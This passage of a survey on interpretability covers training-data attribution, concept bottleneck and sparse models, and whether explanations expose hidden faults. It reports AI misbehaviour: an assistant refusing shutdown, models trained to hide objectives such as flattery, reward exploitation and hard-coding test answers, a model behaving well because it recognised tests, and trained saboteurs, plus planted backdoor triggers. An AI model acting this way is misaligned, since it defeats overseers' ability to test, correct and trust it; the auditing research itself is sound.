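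One of the responses Grosse and colleagues traced was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training texts shared words with the response, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the most influential text was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and the next described a man struggling to survive in a desert. The researchers take this and similar cases as evidence that the models imitate such behaviour from their training data.

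No single training text had much influence on a response. An influence of 1 means that one extra copy of a text makes the whole response about 2.7 times as likely, and values above 0.1 were rare. For a model with 22 billion weights, the most influential 1% of texts accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the response.

Word order affected influence more than the team expected. A text had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the response. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", a text that mentions George Washington only before that phrase would have almost no influence.

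These results cover only the weights in MLP blocks, pretraining, and a fraction of the training texts. The team usually left out texts whose influence was concentrated on a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. The published examples may therefore look more sensible than the method's unfiltered output. The team doesn't know whether the omitted texts are errors or real influences.

### Retraining many networks

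Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, measured the effect of training data by retraining on a huge scale. They trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, about a week's work for a machine with eight GPUs. For each test picture, they then fitted

predicted output = w_0 + Σ w_i × (1 if picture i was in the training half, otherwise 0).

The coefficient w_i is the influence of training picture i. On new random halves of the training data, predictions from these coefficients had a correlation above 0.99 with the networks' average outputs. The team also used the coefficients to test how fragile the networks' answers were. For about half of the test pictures, removing fewer than 200 chosen training pictures, or 0.4% of the data, made the answer wrong.

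This is strong evidence about what the training procedure learns from the data on average. It doesn't explain why one network gave an answer, since two networks trained on the same pictures can differ by chance. The method also takes far too much computation to use on large models.

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, approximate these results with far fewer networks:

1. Replace the network with a straight-line approximation around its trained weights. This turns the problem into logistic regression, for which a good estimate of influence already exists.
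2. Compress each example's gradient, which has one entry per weight, to a few thousand numbers by random projection.
3. Calculate the influences, average over several networks, and set small scores to zero.

The estimate in the first step includes a correction for the lost curvature that caused the first error in the one-number model, but Park and colleagues omit this correction because it had little effect on their scores.

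"TRAK: Attributing Model Behavior at Scale" tested the scores by training networks on 100 random halves of the data. It added up the scores of the examples in each half and checked whether the totals ranked the halves in the same order as the networks' actual outputs. TRAK did about as well as datamodels with, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation. But the rank correlation on CIFAR-10 was only about 0.36 even when TRAK used 100 networks to compute the scores, so they left much of the difference between halves unexplained.

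They also used TRAK to trace facts in mT5-small, a language model with 300 million weights. TRAK was worse than a keyword search at finding the training texts that state a fact. But removing the texts TRAK picked and retraining the model lowered its accuracy on the facts by 34%, compared with 10% for the texts the keyword search picked and only 12% for the texts that state the facts.

A model can learn a fact without reading it stated directly. Park and colleagues suggest that it might learn that the largest pyramid is in Egypt by combining "The largest pyramid is in Giza" with "Giza is a city in Egypt", or learn what to call someone from Korea from "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian". So a source that supports an answer may not be what taught the model to give it.

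### Exact matches in the training text

OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches trillions of training tokens for passages that a model has reproduced word for word. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the program starts at each word of the model's output and uses a sorted index of the training text to find the longest run of words that also occurs there. It then discards any match that lies inside a longer one. It uses no gradients, so it needs the training text but not the network.

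*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) uses OLMoTrace to search the training data of OLMo-2-32B, an open model, for text that matches its answers to moral questions in several languages. Little of the text in the answers matched. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. The paper concludes that copying is concentrated in the reasoning around the judgement. But the decision is much shorter than the reasoning, so it would contain few of the copied tokens even if the model copied at the same rate throughout.

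An exact search can also miss a copied passage that has been slightly changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tests OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points below a rival method at ranking the true source near the top, because each new name breaks the match.

A match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that the model would have written something else without them. Common phrases occur in many documents, and removing one of those documents might not change the output.

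### Tests on language models since 2025

Retraining a model without certain examples is the most direct test of their influence, but it is rare for large models. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports retraining from scratch for only four test passages, after removing up to 100 training examples, or 0.6% of the data. For the other passages, it uses a less compute-intensive measure of how much the chosen examples add. Other studies use practical tasks such as tracing facts or selecting training data, according to *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026).

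The methods have improved. Barez and colleagues describe ASTRA, a 2025 method that calculates influences more accurately than EK-FAC alone. Another 2025 method estimates how the training data affect the range of outputs that repeated training runs could produce. In 2026, Kowal and colleagues traced concepts inside a model, such as sparse autoencoder features, to training examples, which begins to connect a network's training data with its internal computation.

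Better calculations don't guarantee that the scores predict the effects of changing the data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of reweighting or filtering a language model's data. *Under the Influence* (2026) adds that earlier evaluations on pretraining data didn't check whether high-scoring examples had the property that mattered. An example may score highly because of something that merely accompanies that property, as snow accompanies bare necks in the wolf pictures.

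These weaknesses matter if companies use attribution to decide whom to pay for training data, one of the uses that *Under the Influence* mentions. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose whichever method supports their claim, even after others have failed to support it.

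## Can a network be built to be readable from the start?

Every method described so far tries to explain a network after it has been trained. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that engineers should instead use models whose structure people can follow from the start for decisions such as bail, parole and medical diagnosis.

Any explanation simpler than the model will differ from it on some inputs, and even where the explanation matches the model's outputs, it may reach them in a different way. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race. A second model that uses race may closely match its predictions, and a judge who takes the second model as an explanation will wrongly conclude that the first one used race.

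Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It takes over 130 inputs, so if people mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences.

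COMPAS is secret rather than complicated, as Rudin acknowledges, so this comparison is only weak evidence about neural networks. Much of the other evidence also comes from tables whose columns already mean something. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Interpretable results helped more, because they let the team find and correct errors in the data. Pixels, unlike table columns, have no ready-made meaning. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, note that decision trees need features defined beforehand. For pictures and text, the network itself would have to be readable.

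Some replies dispute the claim that readability need not reduce accuracy. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) finds that requiring interpretability can lower accuracy, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on the problem. Restricting a model's form may exclude the most accurate model, but it also makes the model less able to fit noise in the data. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, argues that scientists can learn from an approximate explanation because it can suggest a hypothesis about the world to test. This is compatible with Rudin's position, since a judge setting bail can't run an experiment first. Jacovi and Goldberg, quoted in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), object that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that someone has to verify.

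### Constraints on meaning and on structure

A designer can constrain what a network's units stand for or how they connect. In the wolf detector, the zero weight on h2 is a constraint on how units connect. It guarantees that h2 can't affect the output, whatever h2 responds to, but it doesn't reveal what h1 responds to.

Constraining the meaning of h1 would involve training it to match a label such as "no snow". But every training picture without snow shows a collar, so h1 could match the label perfectly by responding only to collars. Matching the label therefore doesn't guarantee that h1 detects the absence of snow. However, if the output depends on the picture only through labelled units, anyone can change a unit's value and calculate how the output changes.

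### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, build networks of this second kind as follows:

1. People choose a set of concepts, such as "bone spur", and label the training pictures with them.
2. The first part of the network, g, predicts the concepts from the picture: ĉ = g(x).
3. The second part, f, predicts the final label from these predictions alone: ŷ = f(ĉ).
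4. When the network is in use, a person can overwrite any entry of ĉ, and f recalculates the answer.

An engineer can convert an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck model by giving one of its layers exactly one neuron per concept. The part of the network up to that layer, g, predicts the concepts from the input, and the part after it, f, predicts the label from the concepts. Independent training fits f with the true concepts as input, while sequential training uses g's predictions instead. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error.

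The team graded arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays using ten concepts and identified 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs using 112 concepts. The errors for knee grading are root mean square errors on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Model | Knee grade, error | Bird species, error | Bird concepts, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
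| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3%, using a linear probe |

The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on the knee task, but it lowered accuracy on the bird task by 2 to 7 percentage points. It also made the network less dependent on backgrounds. When the researchers gave each species its own type of background in training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test, the ordinary network was wrong 63% of the time and the joint model was wrong 48% of the time.

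To see how a correction works, suppose that f is

grade = 1.0 × narrowing + 0.5 × bone spurs.

A network might score an X-ray 2 for narrowing and 1 for bone spurs, and from those scores predict a grade of 2.5. If a radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets that score to 0, the grade falls to 2.0. In Koh and colleagues' knee experiment, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, but the corrections came from the dataset's labels, not from doctors working with the model.

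Replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones can also increase the error. It did so slightly in a joint knee model that gave the concepts very little weight in training (λ = 0.01). The second part of the network had learned to use the first part's version of the concepts, which no longer matched their names.

### Leakage

Suppose a network has to detect snow, but its only concept is "collar". For animals with collars, it could output a collar score of 0.95 if there is snow and 0.85 if there isn't. A person would read both scores as "collar", but f can tell them apart and answer correctly. If someone confirms the collar in a snowless picture by changing 0.85 to 1, the network will answer "snow".

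Researchers call this leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates it with artificial data in which the concepts contain no information about the label. Networks with graded concept scores still predicted the label with high accuracy. Rounding the scores to yes or no reduced accuracy to nearly 0.5, the level of guessing.

Rounding isn't a complete remedy. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, warn that leakage may occur whatever form the concepts take. The bird data show one way this can happen. The original concept labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give all pictures of a species the same labels. A network can therefore recognise the species and output its standard list of concepts, including "curved beak" when the beak is out of sight. Rounding doesn't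 affect this shortcut. It doesn't work on the knee data, where each X-ray has its own labels.

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the accuracy on birds the concepts can explain. The best classifier given only the original concept labels for each picture identified 37.5% of birds correctly, while published concept models exceed 70%. The concepts could support accuracy above 37.5%, because a single crowd worker labelled each picture and a network may detect finer differences than yes or no, but the gap is large enough to need another explanation.

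To find one, the team limited how much of the picture each concept score could use. They then trained a linear probe to identify the species from the scores alone.

| Area available to each concept score | Concepts correct | Species identified from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture | 95.8% | 72% |
| Patches of 33 by 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| Patches of 17 by 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
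| Patches of 9 by 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Much of the information about species thus came from outside any small patch. Some of the lost information was useful, since a very small patch can't show a wing's shape or pattern. Joint training put species information back into the scores of the 33-pixel network. It raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered the share of correct concepts from 90.4% to 70.6%.

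Even small patches didn't ensure that a score depended on the right part of the bird. When the 33-pixel network was trained with the same concept labels for every picture of a species, its scores peaked near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. It often used the head, which identifies the species well, to predict features of the body. Training on separate labels for each picture changed the figures to 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

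### What later variants give up

Concept embedding models represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score, and use these lists to make the final prediction. This recovers accuracy but lets in information that the visible scores don't show. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron, 2025) describes some of this leakage as present by design.

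Saralajew and colleagues found that, with separate labels for each picture, the embedding model identified 67.5% of birds, compared with 58.2% for an ordinary concept bottleneck. But a probe given only the visible scores reached 52.2% for the embedding model and 57.2% for the bottleneck, so the scores explained less of the embedding model's accuracy than of the bottleneck's.

The team also blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes, this time using an embedding model trained with one list of concepts per species. The concept's score, which ranges from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.034, and blurring a random area lowered it by about half as much. Yet the model changed its species prediction in 19% of cases. This test is better evidence than the saliency maps in Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues' *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which highlighted the whole bird for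 wing and leg concepts, because it measures how blurring changes the score.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) replies in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is benign, because a model without it can't be accurate if the list of concepts leaves out something the task needs. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that a better training objective can allow leakage while keeping corrections effective. Saralajew and colleagues accept this, but want researchers to identify the extra information before crediting the concepts with the model's accuracy. They tested only the bird data and didn't test corrections directly. Benign leakage may be acceptable to someone who only wants to correct mistakes, but a patient who asks for the reasons behind a diagnosis would still get an incomplete list.

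### "This looks like that"

Units in prototype networks get their meaning from examples instead of names. Ji and colleagues define these networks as ones that predict by comparing the input with representative cases learned in training. ProtoPNet, a well-known design from 2019, compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures and adds up the weighted similarities for each class. For example, it can explain why it assigned a bird to a species by showing a similar wing from a training picture.

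The comparison does determine the answer, but the network compares activations, not what people see. A 2021 critique by Hoffmann and colleagues, cited by Saralajew and colleagues, showed that tiny deliberate changes to a picture, or even JPEG compression, could lead ProtoPNet to find similarities that made no sense to people. The highlighted patch can also mislead, because an activation in a deep layer may depend on a much larger area of the picture. Using small patches throughout the network would make the highlighted position accurate, but wouldn't make the network's measure of similarity match a person's judgment.

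### Transformers with few connections

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts needed to predict text. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) therefore limits the connections between neurons instead. The OpenAI team trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually tightened the limit until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

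The team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed the rest of the network at its average activation. The circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model (one without forced zeros) that predicted code equally well. Removing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task, so the circuits were both necessary and sufficient under this kind of ablation.

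The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another indicates whether it is single or double. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where that second signal determines the closing mark. The circuit's parts have only 41 connections to the rest of the model in total, so a researcher might be able to trace it without already knowing the task.

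Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. After 10 tokens, the signal averages 0.2 in a nested list with two opening brackets and 0.1 in a flat list with one, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But after 20 tokens, the average for the nested list also falls to 0.1, so the model should wrongly predict one closing bracket instead of two.

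The full model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment caused the opposite mistake. These mistakes are strong evidence for the explanation, as were the naming errors that researchers predicted in GPT-2 small.

### The cost of sparsity, and progress in 2026

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions, but Gao and colleagues could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce a readable model as capable as the leading ones.

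They also tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse one together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar test with colons had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

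Even when most weights are zero, some concepts in harder tasks still spread over several neurons that also do other work. In July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* examined single weights instead of circuits chosen for one task. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in dense models. Studying weights individually matters because one weight can take part in many circuits, so its role in a single task may be only part of what it does. Cammarata's retrained image networks suggest that ordinary improvements in design might also make neurons readable, without the drawbacks of sparse weights.

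Small circuits are only a proxy for human understanding. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day interpreting each by hand. *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) argues that researchers have to measure whether independent evaluators can understand a model, and can't infer this from the model's design. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such measurement for vision models, in which people try to predict where in a new picture a feature will respond.

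## Do these methods find faults that ordinary testing misses?

An explanation is most useful when it reveals a fault that test scores hide. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a real version of the toy wolf detector. They chose 20 training pictures so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and the classifier learned to identify wolves by the snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. The classifier had mislabelled two of the ten pictures, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. At first 10 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw which patches LIME marked, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

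The researchers had planted an extreme fault, and two of the ten pictures revealed it. The horse classifier that responded to a photographer's tag is a better example, because nobody had planted that fault. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues reported that about a fifth of the horse pictures carried the tag. When they removed it from a picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the picture "horse". These edits, not the heat maps, showed that the classifier relied on the tag.

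Other studies had found that people struggle to detect such shortcuts using explanations. To try to resolve this conflict, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help someone who doesn't already suspect the shortcut.

### Cues that nobody suspects

The team trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They added a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the pictures in one class only. To check that a network had learned the cue, they added it to pictures that the network had put in other classes. If more than 85% of these pictures moved to the cue's class, they counted the network as relying on the cue. A normal network had to stay below 10% for every cue.

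They then compared each saliency map with an ideal map that marks only the cue. On their similarity index, identical maps score 1 and unrelated photographs score close to 0. The table gives the results for pictures with the hospital tag.

| Method | Hands, network relies on tag | Hands, normal network | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
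| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog pictures, the maps marked the tag almost as clearly when the network did not use it as when it did. Clark and colleagues later found much the same with watermarks. The attribution methods did worse with the blurred background, which none of them reliably revealed even when the researchers knew it was there.

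An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may have no reason to look at pictures that contain it, and a map of any other picture can't mark it. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes, with fewer false alarms than the maps, but only when the researchers tested those concepts by name. When they tested only the usual medical concepts, a statistical test couldn't distinguish the faulty network from the normal one. Influence functions ranked tagged training pictures highly, but only if someone chose a tagged test picture.

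The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw only its predictions, and others also saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or influential training pictures. Without a warning about spurious cues, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with any of the explanations. With a warning, the median was 2 for participants who saw TCAV scores and unchanged for the other groups. So participants rejected the faulty classifier only when they had both a warning and a method that tests named concepts.

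The explanations had some effect even without a warning, since SmoothGrad and TCAV users gave a normal classifier a median of 4. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale and probably wouldn't stop a hospital from using a faulty model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective against unknown cues. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as detection. A measurable difference between the explanations of a faulty and a normal network is useful to someone who has both, but an engineer usually has only one network and doesn't know which kind it is.

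### Planted triggers in image classifiers

If the user has no pictures that contain the cause of a fault, a method has to generate them. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether feature visualisation and related methods can do this. They planted 12 triggers in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes:

- Four were small patches. A smiley emoji pasted anywhere in a picture, for example, made the network answer "bullfrog".
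- Four were styles that changed the whole picture, such as the texture of elephant skin, which made it answer "ice cream".
- Four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made it answer "cicada".

For each patch or style, they altered only one training picture in 3,000. The patches and styles then worked on 82–100% of test pictures, and the objects worked on 31–43%. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by 2.9 percentage points, so a normal accuracy test would give little sign that anything was wrong.

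The team first tested 16 saliency methods on pictures that contained a patch, which gave the methods an advantage. Most still struggled to mark the patch better than a simple edge detector did. The team then compared nine methods that synthesise pictures, including two of its own. Nine groups of 100 people each saw the pictures from one method, and a tenth group of 100 saw the pictures from all nine. Participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

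No single method led people to the right answer more than half the time on average. The best ones generated patches that pushed the network towards the wrong answer, or searched for natural pictures with a similar effect. Pictures of inner neurons linked to the wrong answer helped less than pictures of the output neuron, and one common version of feature visualisation failed almost completely. No method revealed the styles. The group that saw the results of all the methods did best, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

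A score of 50% also overstates how many people recognised the trigger. If everyone who didn't recognise it guessed among the eight options, only about 43% recognised it. In practice, people looking for a fault have no list of options. Casper and colleagues also say that networks learn planted triggers unusually strongly, which may make them easier to find than real faults. Even so, these methods found some triggers without any examples of them, which a saliency map can't do.

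### Searching a language model for a hidden behaviour

In 2025 Marks and colleagues set a similar problem for language models, called an auditing game. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored, and trained it not to admit this. Teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Sparse autoencoders helped to extract the hidden goal, but the investigation also used techniques that need no access to the model's internals, such as making the model write the user's next message. Four teams are too few to calculate how much each method added, and a team can't play again once it knows the answer.

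Researchers can run an AI agent on an audit many times, with and without a tool, and compare how often it succeeds. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that uncovered a planted goal. According to the paper, the company was using such agents to audit models like Claude 4.

Sheshadri and colleagues did this on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, defending Russia's geopolitical interests or inventing citations. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it, and all received further training not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any was right.

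| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Automatically varied openings of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Automatically varied conversations in which the model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Automatically varied first words forced into the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Results of an automated audit with standard scenarios | 30.9% |
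| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to activations. The internal tools helped mainly on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker kind of training against confessing, where they raised success from 40% to 47% on average. On models with the stronger training, they made the agent slightly worse. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders added little on any type of model.

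Interpretability methods did help with individual behaviours. On a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with sparse autoencoder features, which led it to ask about AI policy. But it succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, and two of the tools that need no internal access led to 15. On another model, which cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test answers, the features included the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. Honesty steering did harm because steered models often produced false confessions of faults.

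The ranking of the tools depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Having the model continue raw text worked in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, perhaps because it led them to reproduce such documents. On models given the stronger training on conversations, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also concludes that the interpretability of such test models depends strongly on their training. A tool may therefore succeed by detecting traces of the planting that a naturally acquired fault wouldn't leave.

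### When the model could simply have told the auditor

An internal method can also look better than it is if the auditor hasn't asked the model good questions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by training 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten facts, such as a car's colour and horsepower. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. They trained a third of the models to explain their rule truthfully and a third to give a false rule confidently, and gave the rest no training in explanation. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of one tool, then predicted the model's decisions on 90 other cases.

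| Added to the ten decisions | No explanation training | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Plain gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

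When the model's explanation was truthful, no internal method worked better than reading it. Otherwise, the gradient methods helped by about three to five points, and the more elaborate tools didn't help reliably. The best gradient method was relevance patching, which is attribution patching with rules from relevance propagation.

Zhong and colleagues found a likely reason in the scores that each method gave the facts. Whether a fact was part of the rule explained over half of the variation in scores from relevance patching, but about 2% with the logit lens. The logit lens scores depended more on which fact was being scored, which explained 47% of their variation. The logit lens mostly showed that the model was reading about colour or horsepower, whether or not that affected the decision.

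Even the gains from gradients may not have required access to the models' internals. One comparison program without that access generated many possible rules that fitted the ten decisions and took a vote among them. It scored 77.1% on models without explanation training and 78.5% on those that gave false explanations, close to the plain gradient's results. However, the program was given the form of the rules, which an auditor of a real model wouldn't know. Rules over ten labelled facts are also far simpler than most chatbot behaviour, so the benchmark is better evidence of which tools fail in easy conditions than of which would succeed in harder ones.

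### Faults that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in conversations with real users. In one example, Gemma 3 27B explained a short program containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, it said that randomNum(10, 2) gives numbers from 2 to 9, when the function actually gives 2 to 11. An AI agent suspected that the names "max" and "min" were misleading the model and changed them to "a" and "b". The model then made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts.

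The team collected many such experiments and turned them into a test. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated whether the change would alter the behaviour. It could also use activation oracles, a natural language autoencoder or sparse autoencoder features. None of these tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors, and after an overnight search for better ways to use the tools.

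Members of the team had helped develop two of the three tools, so unfamiliarity is an unlikely explanation. The team suggests that planted behaviours are easier to detect because they show up as concepts absent from the prompt. In ordinary conversations, the cause is usually something in the prompt, and the tools described both the cause and the behaviour without connecting them. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the proposed changes that did alter the behaviour.

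The test excluded activation patching and steering because changing the model's internal state comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to forecast. Its results therefore count against these ways of reading activations, but not against causal methods. The test also covers only behaviour whose cause someone could find by editing the prompt, which costs one or two dollars per investigation. Karvonen and colleagues accept that internal tools matter most where no such check exists, but think failure on the easier cases is a bad sign for the harder ones.

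Ordinary questioning can produce false alarms. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model that could only request predictions found the planted flaws in 32 medical models in 96% of runs, but many of the other problems it reported failed a check on the medical model. The surprising relationships it reported between patients' data and the predictions held in later patients no more often than those found by a standard statistical scan.

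### What developers report

The clearest case of internal methods changing the result of a developer's tests is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose system card (a report on the tests run on a new model) appeared in September 2025. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in order to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations associated with this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%.

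This looks like a fault that ordinary testing missed. But steering can produce bad behaviour that the model wouldn't otherwise show, such as the false confessions in the auditing benchmark. The DeepMind team considers such side effects a core difficulty in this kind of work. The 8% is therefore good evidence that the 0% was unreliable, but weaker evidence of how the model behaves when it believes a situation is real.

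Karvonen and colleagues describe similar uses in the system cards for Sonnet 4.5 and the 2026 model Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's researchers looked for signs that a model recognised a test without saying so, reasoned about whoever was grading it, or had negative emotions it didn't express. These questions have no known answers, and in the cards Anthropic mostly hedges about how far to trust the tools.

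Anthropic has also tested a whole audit on planted faults. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did. The result is also for the audit as a whole, so it doesn't show how much internal methods contributed.

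### Solving problems or understanding the machine

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should choose a practical problem, find a measurable proxy for it, and try the simplest methods first. Its best argument is its own experience with sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024 the team judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations, but nobody knew what a given reduction in error was worth. The team learned more from practical tests, such as the comparison with probes on harmful prompts. The direction that worked on Sonnet 4.5 came from one pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

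The team calls work on complete reverse-engineering one bet among several and would judge it by the same practical results. One reader objects to that standard in a reply to the post, arguing that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, so demanding practical results within ten years would exclude the most important discoveries. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* also objects, arguing that internal methods require the work of studying the machine but compete with simpler methods that don't, so research survives by winning that comparison rather than by producing understanding.

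*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* identifies Leo Gao as a leading advocate of the ambitious programme, which seeks a full understanding of networks from the bottom up. The best reason for pursuing it is that a complete account of a mechanism could reveal faults nobody has thought of, because it would also apply to inputs nobody has tried. Testing a method on tasks with known answers can't show whether it would find such faults. In a small example from Gao's work on weight-sparse transformers, a bracket-closing circuit correctly predicted mistakes on long lists.

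Such accounts are far from covering a large model, and some skeptics think they never will. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies that networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, so they should be easier to understand than living things. Full access to a network makes experiments easier, but it doesn't ensure that the resulting explanation is short enough to use.

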